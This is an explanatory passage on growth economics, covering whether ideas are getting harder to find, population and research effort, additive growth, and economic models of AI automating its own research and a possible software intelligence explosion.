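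There may also be many more potential researchers. Women were less than 3% of US inventors in 1976 and still less than 12% in 2016. Jones estimates that if development in countries such as China and India multiplied the world's researchers by three to seven, incomes would eventually be 44% to 91% higher. This might add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth for a century, which would be another temporary boost, though a long one.

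The figures in the table are rough, and Jones presents them that way. He infers the 0.7 points for research by assuming that the returns to research are a third, which makes population growth worth 0.3 points, and assigning the rest of the growth in ideas to the rising research share. If the returns were two thirds, population would account for about 0.7 points and research for 0.3. Long-run growth would then be twice as high, but still only a third of what Americans have been used to.

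### Better researchers instead of more

Research effort could keep growing without more people if each generation of researchers were more capable than the last. Jones doubts that education can achieve this. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive, 20 years make them about 2.7 times as productive. But the next generation, with the same 20 years of schooling, would be no more productive than this one.

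The economist Robert Lucas built a model in 1988 in which education raises skill indefinitely. This requires people to learn in proportion to the skill they already have, so that a child whose parents have twice as much skill learns twice as much in every hour of school. Jones finds almost no evidence for that. Contrary to what the model implies, countries with more schooling have also not grown permanently faster, and growth did not rise with schooling over the twentieth century.

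### A shrinking population

If the number of researchers is constant, technology improves for ever, only more and more slowly. If the number shrinks at a steady rate, technology stops improving altogether. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones assumes that everyone contributes to ideas and that the population falls at a constant rate, η. Technology then approaches a ceiling:

highest A = A₀·(1 + βg₀/(λη))^(1/β)

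Here g₀ is the growth rate of technology at the start.

The reason is simplest when λ is 1. A population that falls by 1% a year will do only as much research in the whole of the future as today's population could do in 100 years, because the shrinking yearly contributions add up to a finite total. With technology growing by 1% a year at first and β at 3, that is enough to raise it by 59%. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2, the gain is 91%. Most of the gain comes early. Technology gets halfway to its ceiling in about 49 years in the first case and 73 in the second. (Jones's article gives 85 to 133 years, which are the right figures for a population that falls by half a percent a year.)

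Romer's rule doesn't prevent this. With β at 0 and the same starting figures, the outcome is much better, but technology still approaches a ceiling, at 2.7 times its present level. Economists who disagree about whether ideas get harder to find should therefore agree that a permanently shrinking number of researchers would end growth.

Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet" and contrasts it with an "Expanding Cosmos", in which population and incomes rise forever. Which one occurs depends on whether women have, on average, slightly more or slightly fewer than two children. Jones also models a society that can choose its birth rate, and finds that if the society waits too long to raise that rate, it may still end up with an Empty Planet even if it follows the best policy from then on.

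The calculation makes the strong assumption that the population will shrink forever. Jones notes that groups with large families might become a larger share of the population, and mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, whose women have had more than seven children each in recent decades. The share of people who do research could also rise for a long time while the population falls. Finally, the calculation assumes that only people do research.

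### Theories in which constant effort is enough

Economists call Jones's theory "semi-endogenous" because growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which is set outside the model. In a fully endogenous theory such as Romer's, a constant number of researchers produces exponential growth for ever, and a government can raise the growth rate permanently by subsidising research. In Jones's theory, the subsidy raises the level of technology but speeds up growth only temporarily.

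Jones (1998), in *Growth*, objects that Romer's rule needs β to be exactly 0. If β is even slightly positive, growth with constant effort eventually fades. If it is negative, each discovery makes the next so much easier that growth explodes. This is a good reason to doubt predictions about the very long run. It matters less over a century or two, because a β of 0.2 gives results quite close to Romer's (see the table above).

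The 1995 evidence was a bigger problem for fully endogenous theories, and several economists tried to resolve it. *Growth Without Scale Effects*, by Alwyn Young, accepts that larger markets had brought more research without faster growth, and draws on the work of S. C. Gilfillan, a museum curator who wrote about invention in the 1930s. Models by Peretto, by Aghion and Howitt, and by Dinopoulos and Thompson share its central idea that a larger economy has more kinds of product and spreads its researchers across them.

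Suppose a country has a million researchers and 1,000 products, so that 1,000 people work on improving each product. If the population, the researchers and the products all double, there are still 1,000 researchers per product. Each product improves as fast as before, although the country has twice as many researchers. Writing B for the number of products:

growth rate of A = δS/B

If B rises in proportion to the population, growth depends on the share of people who do research rather than the number who do. A constant population can then sustain exponential growth, and a lasting rise in the research share can permanently speed it up. Population growth still helps because people benefit from having more products to choose from.

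Jones points out that this requires β to be exactly 0 for each product and the number of products to rise exactly in proportion to the population. If the number of products grows more slowly than the population, research per product rises and growth accelerates, which is the problem these models were meant to solve. If it grows faster, research per product falls toward zero, and the only growth left comes from the increasing variety of products, at a rate that again depends on population growth.

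The American record does not entirely support these models either. The number of researchers increased about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s while the population grew by about 60%, so researchers' share of the population roughly tripled, but growth did not triple. Defenders can reply that spending is a better measure than headcount, and research spending was about the same share of US output in the late 1980s as in the early 1960s. A better test is whether ideas get harder to find within a single product line, where a growing variety of products can't dilute research effort. Jones cites evidence from several industries that they do.

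Critics can make a similar objection to Jones, whose model needs population to grow at a constant percentage rate. Jones answers that population, unlike ideas or education, has a physical reason to grow in proportion to its size, because people come from other people just as cells come from other cells. Bacteria that double every 20 minutes would outweigh the Earth in two days if they had enough food. But a human population grows this way only while couples keep having more than two children, so the theory explains how exponential growth could arise but doesn't guarantee it.

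### Growth in cycles

In Jones's equation, technology approaches its steady growth rate smoothly. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the path may not be smooth when progress happens in separate periods and some knowledge becomes obsolete in each one. If β is high and the stock of knowledge happens to be above its trend, researchers find very little that is new, and obsolescence reduces the stock to below its trend. Ideas then become easy to find again, researchers discover a great many, and the stock rises back above its trend.

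In Le Van and colleagues' main example, population grows by 10% per period and half of all knowledge becomes obsolete. Cycles appear when β is above about 4. At a β of 4.5, knowledge alternates between about 33% above its trend and 15% below it. The estimate of β for the US economy is about 3.1, and the model is stable at that value. Le Van and colleagues describe the cyclical settings as a stress test, not a calibration.

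The rate of obsolescence matters even more than β. If only 2% of knowledge becomes obsolete per period, the condition for cycles requires a β of nearly 100. Half of all knowledge might realistically become obsolete in one period if a period lasted a generation, but then researchers would also have to take a generation to respond to how hard ideas had become to find.

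## Studies of research effort and what it yields

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and two colleagues, 2020) is the source of the estimate that β is about 3 for the American economy. The four economists compared how fast technologies improved with how much research went into them, and concluded that research effort has risen steeply while each researcher achieves less. They studied individual products as well as the whole economy to test theories like Young's, in which research on any single product stays as productive as ever.

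### Counting researchers

Their measure is research productivity:

research productivity = growth rate of A / S

If 1,000 researchers raise a crop's yield by 2% a year in one decade, and the same improvement takes 2,000 researchers in the next, research productivity has halved. Under Romer's rule, research productivity would stay constant.

Bloom and colleagues mostly calculate S, the effective number of researchers, by dividing research spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. A company that spends $100 million when these graduates earn an average of $50,000 has 2,000 effective researchers. If spending and earnings both double, it still has 2,000. The method converts spending on laboratories and computers into the number of researchers the same money could have hired.

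In the working-paper version of the article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) apply this to the United States since the 1930s. They measure technology by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic growth left after subtracting the growth of labour and capital. Research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, since TFP growth slowed by less than a factor of two. Research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

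Dividing research spending by average earnings may overcount recent researchers. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, and average earnings then rise more slowly than the pay of an equally able person. In their *Online Appendix*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) try adding 1% a year to the growth in earnings, and separately try dividing by GDP per person. Research productivity then falls by 4.1% or 4.4% a year instead of about 5%, halving every 16 or 17 years. (The appendix prints 13 years beside the 4.1% figure, which must be a mistake.) β falls from 3.4 to 2.5 or 2.6. A plain headcount of American researchers also rises at about the same pace as the spending measure, so the choice of measure matters less than it might seem.

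### Moore's law

Computer chips are the best example of steady doubling that took growing effort. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by 35% a year. That pace held from 1971 to 2014, which is 21 or 22 doublings and a roughly three-million-fold increase. Transistor counts alone give no sign that progress was getting harder, but the number of researchers rose 18-fold over the same period, doubling about every ten years.

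Bloom and colleagues put β for chips at 0.2. By the rule in the previous section, each doubling then requires 2^0.2, or 1.15, times as much research as the one before. After 20 doublings, the next one requires 16 times as much research as the first.

We can also estimate what would have happened if the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level. With β at 0.2 and λ at 1, the first doubling would have taken just over two years, only slightly longer than it actually took. By 2014, there would have been only about ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, and the next doubling would have taken more than eight years.

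The 18-fold figure depends on which research is counted. It includes all research spending by specialist chip companies such as Intel, but only part of the spending by conglomerates such as IBM, based on the share of their patents that concern semiconductors. If every company's spending is weighted by its patent share, the increase is 8-fold. The blog Nintil points out that Intel has a large influence on the results, and asks whether ideas got harder to find or some companies got worse at finding them.

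In a 2021 critique, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues try to show that there may have been no increase at all. They halve the 8-fold figure because semiconductor patents also cover solar cells and sensors. They then divide by four because the most gifted engineers may have moved into software, and halve the result because large old companies may be slow and bureaucratic. That leaves half as many effective researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

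Guzey and colleagues acknowledge that these last three adjustments are guesses, and they think it extremely unlikely that effort really stayed constant. Bureaucracy also differs from the other explanations, because if it makes researchers less productive, a company still needs more of them to keep up the pace. The point about talent is stronger. Bloom and colleagues reply that spending figures already account for talent, since less able researchers earn less, but a researcher who is four times as productive rarely earns four times as much.

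If the critics are partly right and research effort rose less than 18-fold, chips look even more favourable. An 18-fold rise means transistors doubled about five times for each doubling of researchers. An 8-fold rise would mean about seven times, and a 4-fold rise about eleven.

### Crops, medicine and firms

The table gives the 2017 estimates for each field. Ranges span estimates based on different measures of research or output. The last column gives the returns to research, λ/β, assuming λ = 1.

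| Field | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | Doublings per doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Transistors on a chip | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 6.2% to 9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 4.4% to 7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 3.3% to 6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
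| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 3.4% fall to 1.3% rise | −0.9 to 2.5 | 0.4 at a β of 2.5 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | | |
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | 0.6% to 5.7% | | |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 6.1% to 10.1% | | |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 3.7% to 7.2% | | |
| Large US firms | Three decades | 4.5% to 14.5% | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |

American farmers roughly doubled their yields of the four crops between 1960 and 2015, while research on seeds and crop protection grew much faster. Yields are a noisy measure of research because they also depend on the weather, pests and what farmers spend on fertiliser. Cotton is the one exception to the decline in research productivity, and only on one of its two measures of research spending.

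For drugs, Bloom and colleagues count the new compounds that American regulators approve each year. The number shows little trend, although drug companies' research effort rose 9-fold. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, but it then partly recovered and by 2014 was down by a factor of 5. Counting approvals gives a minor drug the same weight as a breakthrough.

For diseases, the output is years of life saved by lower death rates, and the input is the number of scientific publications or clinical trials. Progress against cancer got easier between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then harder. The table has no β for medicine because these outputs are not percentage growth rates.

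The firm data cover publicly traded companies that report research spending. Among 469 firms with three decades of data, research effort rose 3.8-fold on average, while sales growth per researcher fell by a factor of 9.2. Research productivity rose in about 12% of these firms and stayed roughly constant in 4%. These data are weaker evidence than the case studies because sales can grow for reasons unrelated to research. Young firms also tend to grow faster than old ones, so following the same firms for decades would show some decline even if ideas had not become harder to find.

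### Why chips differ from the economy

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, but chips have a much lower β because their technology grew much faster. Bloom and colleagues calculate β by dividing the rate of decline in research productivity by the growth rate of technology. This gives 0.2 for chips (about 7% divided by 35%) and more than 3 for the economy (about 5% divided by 1.5%).

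Chip technology advanced far more each year than technology in the whole economy. Each doubling of transistors made the next one only 15% harder, but the doublings came every two years. When technology in the whole economy doubles, the next doubling takes more than ten times as much research. If American research effort had stopped growing when TFP was rising by 1.5% a year, the next doubling of TFP would have taken about 190 years instead of 46.

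Companies kept hiring chip researchers despite falling returns because almost every industry wanted better chips, whereas few people would pay for 18 times as much research on wheat.

Counting transistors may overstate progress in chips, since twice as many transistors don't make a computer twice as useful. But the appendix still gives a β of only 0.3 when progress is measured by the chip industry's total factor productivity (TFP). The difference between chips and the economy is too large for the choice of measure alone to explain.

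The last column of the table is also more reliable than the β column, because the β estimates depend on Bloom and colleagues' assumption that λ is 1. If λ is really 0.75, each β falls by a quarter, to 0.15 for chips and about 2.6 for the economy, but the last column stays the same. To separate λ from β, economists would need a case in which research effort suddenly jumped or collapsed. In most of their data, effort and technology rise together for decades, and many pairs of λ and β fit that pattern equally well.

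Researchers in one field also use discoveries from others. Chip designers benefit from better chemistry, optics and manufacturing equipment, and the chip estimates can include or leave out research by equipment makers. A field's β therefore describes how hard progress was while other fields were advancing too, and it might have been higher if they had not advanced.

Estimates for just four crops range from below zero to above 7, so neither the chip figure nor the whole-economy figure is a safe guess for a technology that nobody has measured. Research on AI software, for example, needs its own estimate. All the figures in the table describe research done by people over the past few decades.

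### What counts as an idea

Guzey and colleagues object that the word "ideas" in the title of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is misleading. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises technology by a fixed percentage, and they admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title. If an idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, the productivity of chip research would have risen about 64,000-fold.

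This objection matters much more for chips than elsewhere. Counting progress in fixed amounts instead of percentages reduces the yearly fall in research productivity by the technology's growth rate. For corn, that is about 1.4 percentage points, so research productivity still falls by 5% to 9% a year. For the US economy, it still falls by almost 4%. Chips improved so fast that their research productivity rises by a wide margin instead of falling. The only other rise is a small one, for firms measured by their stock-market value, which grew slightly faster than research productivity fell. Doubling times depend on percentage growth, so the definition that Bloom and colleagues use is the right one for claims about them.

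Guzey and colleagues make a stronger case about consistency. Life expectancy and crop yields both rose in roughly straight lines, but Bloom and colleagues measure medical progress in years of life and crop progress in percentages. The medical results therefore can't be compared directly with the others.

### Progress that the statistics miss

TFP is an awkward measure of technology because recessions, bad management and misused resources also affect it. Guzey and colleagues note that American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. In the same years, the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970.

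Free products cause a related problem. When people switched from buying the Encyclopaedia Britannica to using Wikipedia, they got a far larger encyclopedia, but measured output fell. If many talented researchers work on free products, their effort counts as an input, but much of what they achieve is missing from measured output.

Errors in measuring growth could change β substantially without changing the finding that research productivity has fallen. If true technological growth was twice the measured rate in every decade, research productivity would still have fallen just as fast, but β for the economy would halve to 1.7, and each doubling of research effort would yield about 0.6 doublings of technology instead of 0.3. For research productivity not to have fallen at all, growth would have had to speed up 23-fold since the 1930s, to more than 30% a year, which statisticians are unlikely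 to have missed.

Another objection is that progress comes from new kinds of product. Guzey and colleagues point out that economists in an earlier century might have studied gears or vacuum tubes and missed the transistor. Bloom and colleagues answer that figures for the whole economy, which include whatever new products add to TFP, show the same decline. They concede that all the additional research might have gone into improving existing products, while a constant number of people kept inventing new ones as easily as ever. They consider this unlikely in a growing economy, because researchers would have good reason to switch to the easier work of inventing new products.

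Research productivity could fall even if easy discoveries weren't running out. Companies may be spending more on research that protects their market position, or several may be pursuing the same dead ends. If so, better institutions could reverse part of the decline. The usual explanation, that the easiest ideas were found first, better fits the breadth of the evidence, but these studies can't separate the causes.

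### Growth by constant amounts

All of this assumes that technology in the whole economy has grown at a fairly steady percentage rate. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) argues that it has instead grown by a roughly constant amount each year. If American TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.0245 a year, which was 2.45% at the start but has become a smaller percentage as TFP has grown.

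Philippon compares two ways to forecast total factor productivity (TFP) in 1983 from its record since the Second World War. One assumes that TFP will keep growing by the same percentage each year, and the other assumes that it will keep growing by the same amount. Both models fit the data up to 1983 about equally well, but by 2019 the constant-percentage forecast is far too high and the constant-amount forecast is close. Philippon also tests the models on 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, and the constant-percentage model's ten-year forecast errors are 30% to 60% larger.

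If TFP rises by the same amount each year, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Growth in output per hour slows less, because better technology makes it worthwhile to use more machines. If capital earns 30% of income, as Philippon assumes, output per hour rises with TFP to the power of 1.43, and each doubling takes 1.62 times as long as the last. The table extends the American trend from 1947.

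| Doubling | TFP: time taken (year reached) | Output per hour: time taken (year reached) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 years (1988) | 25 years (1972) |
| 2 | 82 years (2069) | 41 years (2014) |
| 3 | 163 years (2233) | 67 years (2081) |

People would still get richer by a larger amount each year, even as the percentage growth rate fell towards zero.

The later dates hold only if the yearly addition stays constant, and it has changed before. Philippon finds that it rose in the United States around 1930, after factories had adopted electricity, and in Britain between 1650 and 1700 and again around 1830. Over several centuries, a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can look much like an exponential curve. So his result is strong evidence about the decades between these increases but weak evidence about the very long run. Some of the straightness might also be measurement error,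 if statisticians miss more progress now than they did in 1950.

A more formal test supports the additive model. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) let the trend drift over time in both the additive and exponential models and score their ten-year forecasts of American TFP. Data up to 1960 do not settle the question, but with data up to 2022, almost all the weight goes to the additive model, even if the test starts out weighted heavily towards the exponential one. Professional forecasters' predictions also fit the additive model better. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a curve that bends upwards more gently than an exponential.

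Bloom and colleagues had already addressed this kind of evidence in their 2021 reply to Guzey and colleagues. They argued that if exponentially growing research yields only linear growth in technology, exponential growth is even harder to achieve than they had claimed.

The remaining disagreement is about how fast innovative effort has grown. Jones and colleagues infer that β is close to 1 in the notation used here, the value at which constant research effort adds a constant amount to technology each year. But measured research effort has been growing by about 4% a year. If effort grew that fast and the yearly additions still stayed constant, β must be nearer 4. Jones and colleagues reply that formal research is only a fraction of all innovation, and that economists have little research data from before the Second World War. A β of 1 would therefore require total innovative effort, including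 unrecorded tinkering in workshops and offices, to have stayed roughly constant while the number of professional researchers grew rapidly.

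## Models in which AI researchers multiply like a population

Kremer's loop from ideas to people and back to ideas broke when richer couples stopped having more children. In the essay *1960*, Alexander suggests that AI could restore the loop. Money no longer produces more researchers through food and large families, but it could buy computers that run AI researchers.

Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth contains the same idea. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) summarises it as a new loop alongside the old one, in which more ideas lead to more AI systems, which lead to more ideas.

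It takes more than 20 years to raise and educate a human researcher, but an AI researcher is a copy of a trained model and can start work as soon as a computer is available to run it. Davidson and Daniel Eth estimate in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the computers needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years many millions. However, the first AI systems able to do all of AI research might think slowly. If each needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

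Kremer assumed in his basic model that population adjusts immediately to the size that technology can support. This is a rough approximation for people but nearly true for copies of an AI model. Chips take the place of land, and better software lets the same chips support more AI researchers.

### The loop with a fixed stock of chips

Suppose that AI systems do all AI research and that the stock of chips, C, never changes. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, measured by how many researchers each chip can run. Research effort is then:

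S = C·A

A discovery that halves the computing each AI researcher needs doubles the number of researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

When A doubles, the extra researchers multiply the growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With a constant number of human researchers, the factor was 2^β, so progress always slowed if ideas got harder to find. With AI researchers, progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, which means the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1.

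The table compares two cases in which β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months. They differ only in how much the researchers duplicate each other's work.

| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Each doubling compared with the last | 7% shorter | 7% longer |
| Third doubling | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 11.2 months |
| Time for 10 doublings (1,000-fold) | 3.7 years | 7.0 years |
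| Time for 20 doublings (a million-fold) | 5.6 years | 20.9 years |
| Infinity reached | After 7.5 years | Never |

After three doublings, the two cases would be hard to tell apart with real data. Even in the slower case, software improves a thousandfold in seven years without any new chips.

Papers on this subject use the letter r for different things. Eth and Davidson use it for λ/β, as here. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A, 1+λ−β. In the two cases above, Ord's r is 1.1 and 0.9 instead of 1.2 and 0.8. Both versions equal 1 when λ = β, but their other values generally differ.

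The ratio r = λ/β determines whether each doubling is shorter than the last, but how quickly they shorten also depends on λ. When r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last if λ is 1, and 79% as long if λ is 0.5.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same chips can run two researchers. How quickly efficiency doubles again depends on how many papers the next doubling needs.

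| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Time | Papers needed if each takes 1.5 times as many | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.8 months | 6.8 | 0.8 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the second, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, and the equation reaches infinity after eight months. The dividing line between the cases is where the number of papers needed doubles each time, which would keep the doubling time at two months forever.

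Progress can also be fast below the threshold. If r is 0.7, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software therefore improves about 30-fold in under a year before progress slows to a more ordinary pace.

### Estimates of r for AI software

The β of about 3 for the American economy would put AI research far below the threshold, and the 0.2 for computer chips would put it far above, but neither figure describes AI software. Economists can't yet observe AI systems doing all of the research, so they estimate r from the years when people did it. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional test, which compares the rate of algorithmic improvement with the growth rate of research inputs. If the algorithms improved faster, r is above 1.

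Eth and Davidson start with image recognition, where the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared this with growth in the number of researchers and estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of algorithm run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that check whether a logical formula can be true. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives about 4. They advise readers to take this last estimate with "an especially large grain of salt".

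They then adjust for what the data leave out. Better prompting, fine-tuning and tools might double r, and new capabilities might double it again, so their best guess is 1 to 4. But the historical gains came while the stock of chips was growing quickly, so they lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock. These adjustments are judgements that affect the answer about as much as the data do.

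*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a new estimate and lists others by Davidson and Houlden, by Erdil and colleagues, and by Ho and Whitfill.

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several, with chips fixed | | 0.5–2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
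| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only one range lies entirely above 1, but it is the one for language models, the most relevant field. All these values are far higher than the 0.3 for the American economy.

Tadepalli gets 1.07 by dividing the doubling time of research effort by the doubling time of AI software efficiency. Research effort, measured by staff at leading AI companies, grows about 2.4-fold a year and doubles every 9.7 months. Software efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and doubles every 9 months.

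The count of researchers is debatable. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grow by only about 23% a year, which would put r above 4. If the chips researchers use for experiments also count as an input, research effort has grown faster and r falls to 0.8.

### How fast software becomes more efficient

Researchers disagree even more about the other growth rate. Tadepalli averages four estimates, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several more. The last column of the table shows the r that each estimate implies if research effort grows at Tadepalli's rate.

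| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, only changes that help equally at any scale | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
| Initial training of small language models | 1.5-fold | 0.5 |
| Initial training of the largest language models | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Initial training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
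| Running open models at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| All language-model software, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.5 |
| All language-model software, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.7 |

The first row comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old designs with and without individual improvements. The team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more as models get larger contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only 2.6 from everything else.

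If that is right, much of the past progress in software depended on progress in hardware. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computing power to use them. In that example, AI soon stops improving once the number of chips stops growing, however many algorithms researchers discover. But they also suggest that people may have found algorithms suited to large computers because computers were getting larger. Researchers with a fixed number of chips would have a strong reason to look for different algorithms.

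For a software intelligence explosion, the best measure is the computing needed to run a model at a given level of performance, because this determines how many AI researchers the chips can support. Tadepalli gives the estimate based on this measure half the weight, although it relies on a few open models over about 19 months. The price of a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but price is a poor substitute because the fall partly reflects cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and extra training that makes models cheaper to run.

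### More researchers and more capable researchers

In the simple loop, enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Adding more students won't help if they would all miss the same ideas.

Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work each unit of computing does on those tasks. Tadepalli likens efficiency gains to population growth because they let a fixed stock of chips run more AI researchers. An explosion happens only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough.

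If efficiency improves but capability does not, people become the bottleneck. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks, and no task can make up for a shortage of another. Even with unlimited free AI labour, human researchers could at most move from the automated half to the other half, which would double the total. In general, the largest possible increase is:

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. When σ is 0, more work on one task can't make up for less on another at all.

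| Share of tasks AI can do | Largest increase if σ = 0 | Largest increase if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 6-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 370-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 130,000-fold |

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the lagging tasks "weak links" and argue in a 2026 working paper that these tasks restrain the growth explosion. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, but an explosion is still possible if the share they keep shrinks quickly enough.

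If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, it can do more kinds of task, but the chips provide no more labour in total. Each doubling of technology then takes longer than the last, as it does with a human population that has stopped growing.

Tadepalli estimates capability using the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. Each doubling automates an estimated 60% of the work that previously only people could do. That estimate depends on just 15 tasks longer than four hours and on the assumption that even longer tasks follow the same pattern.

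Both conditions have a return that must exceed 1. For efficiency it is the 1.07 given above, and for capability it is 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs:

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both are fast enough, so AI progress explodes | 49% |
| Only capability is fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency is fast enough | 7% |
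| Neither is fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on which inputs the simulations sample, and their range for efficiency progress, roughly 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, leaves out both the lowest and the highest rates in the earlier table. The simulations are more useful for showing which measurement matters most. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

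The model also treats AI that surpasses the best human at a task as merely more efficient at it. AI systems with much better judgement than any person about which experiments to run might speed up research in ways that no number of ordinary copies could, so the model may understate their effect.

### Loops through chips and money

A software intelligence explosion is a demanding case because the stock of chips does not grow. In practice, better AI earns money that can buy more chips, and it may help design them. This is closer to the historical population loop, in which technology increased output, which supported more people.

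*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research that make each other more productive and an economy that funds them. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, even if no single loop could. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years.

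Cunningham and colleagues show how such loops combine in a simplified model. The strength of a loop is the product of the responses along it, and the strengths of different loops add up. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.8, which is too weak to accelerate growth by itself. If two loops through revenue and chips add 0.15 each, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

Loops through money and factories also take longer, since someone has to build the power stations and chip plants. The six-year result depends on the trends behind it as well as the form of the model. But it shows why an r of 0.8 for software alone wouldn't rule out an explosion.

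People still do much of the research, so the loop is only partly closed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its strength with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI tests. In their model, progress would sustain its own acceleration if research became at least 15% more productive with each extra point on the index. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and engineers there reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using AI. That works out to 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the gain per point has been rising.

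The 15% threshold assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, as fast as research effort grows. If the tenfold estimate is right, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough and this result would reverse too.

### Bottlenecks in experiments and duplicated work

AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If a million AI researchers have to share enough chips for the experiments of a thousand, most of them may have little to do.

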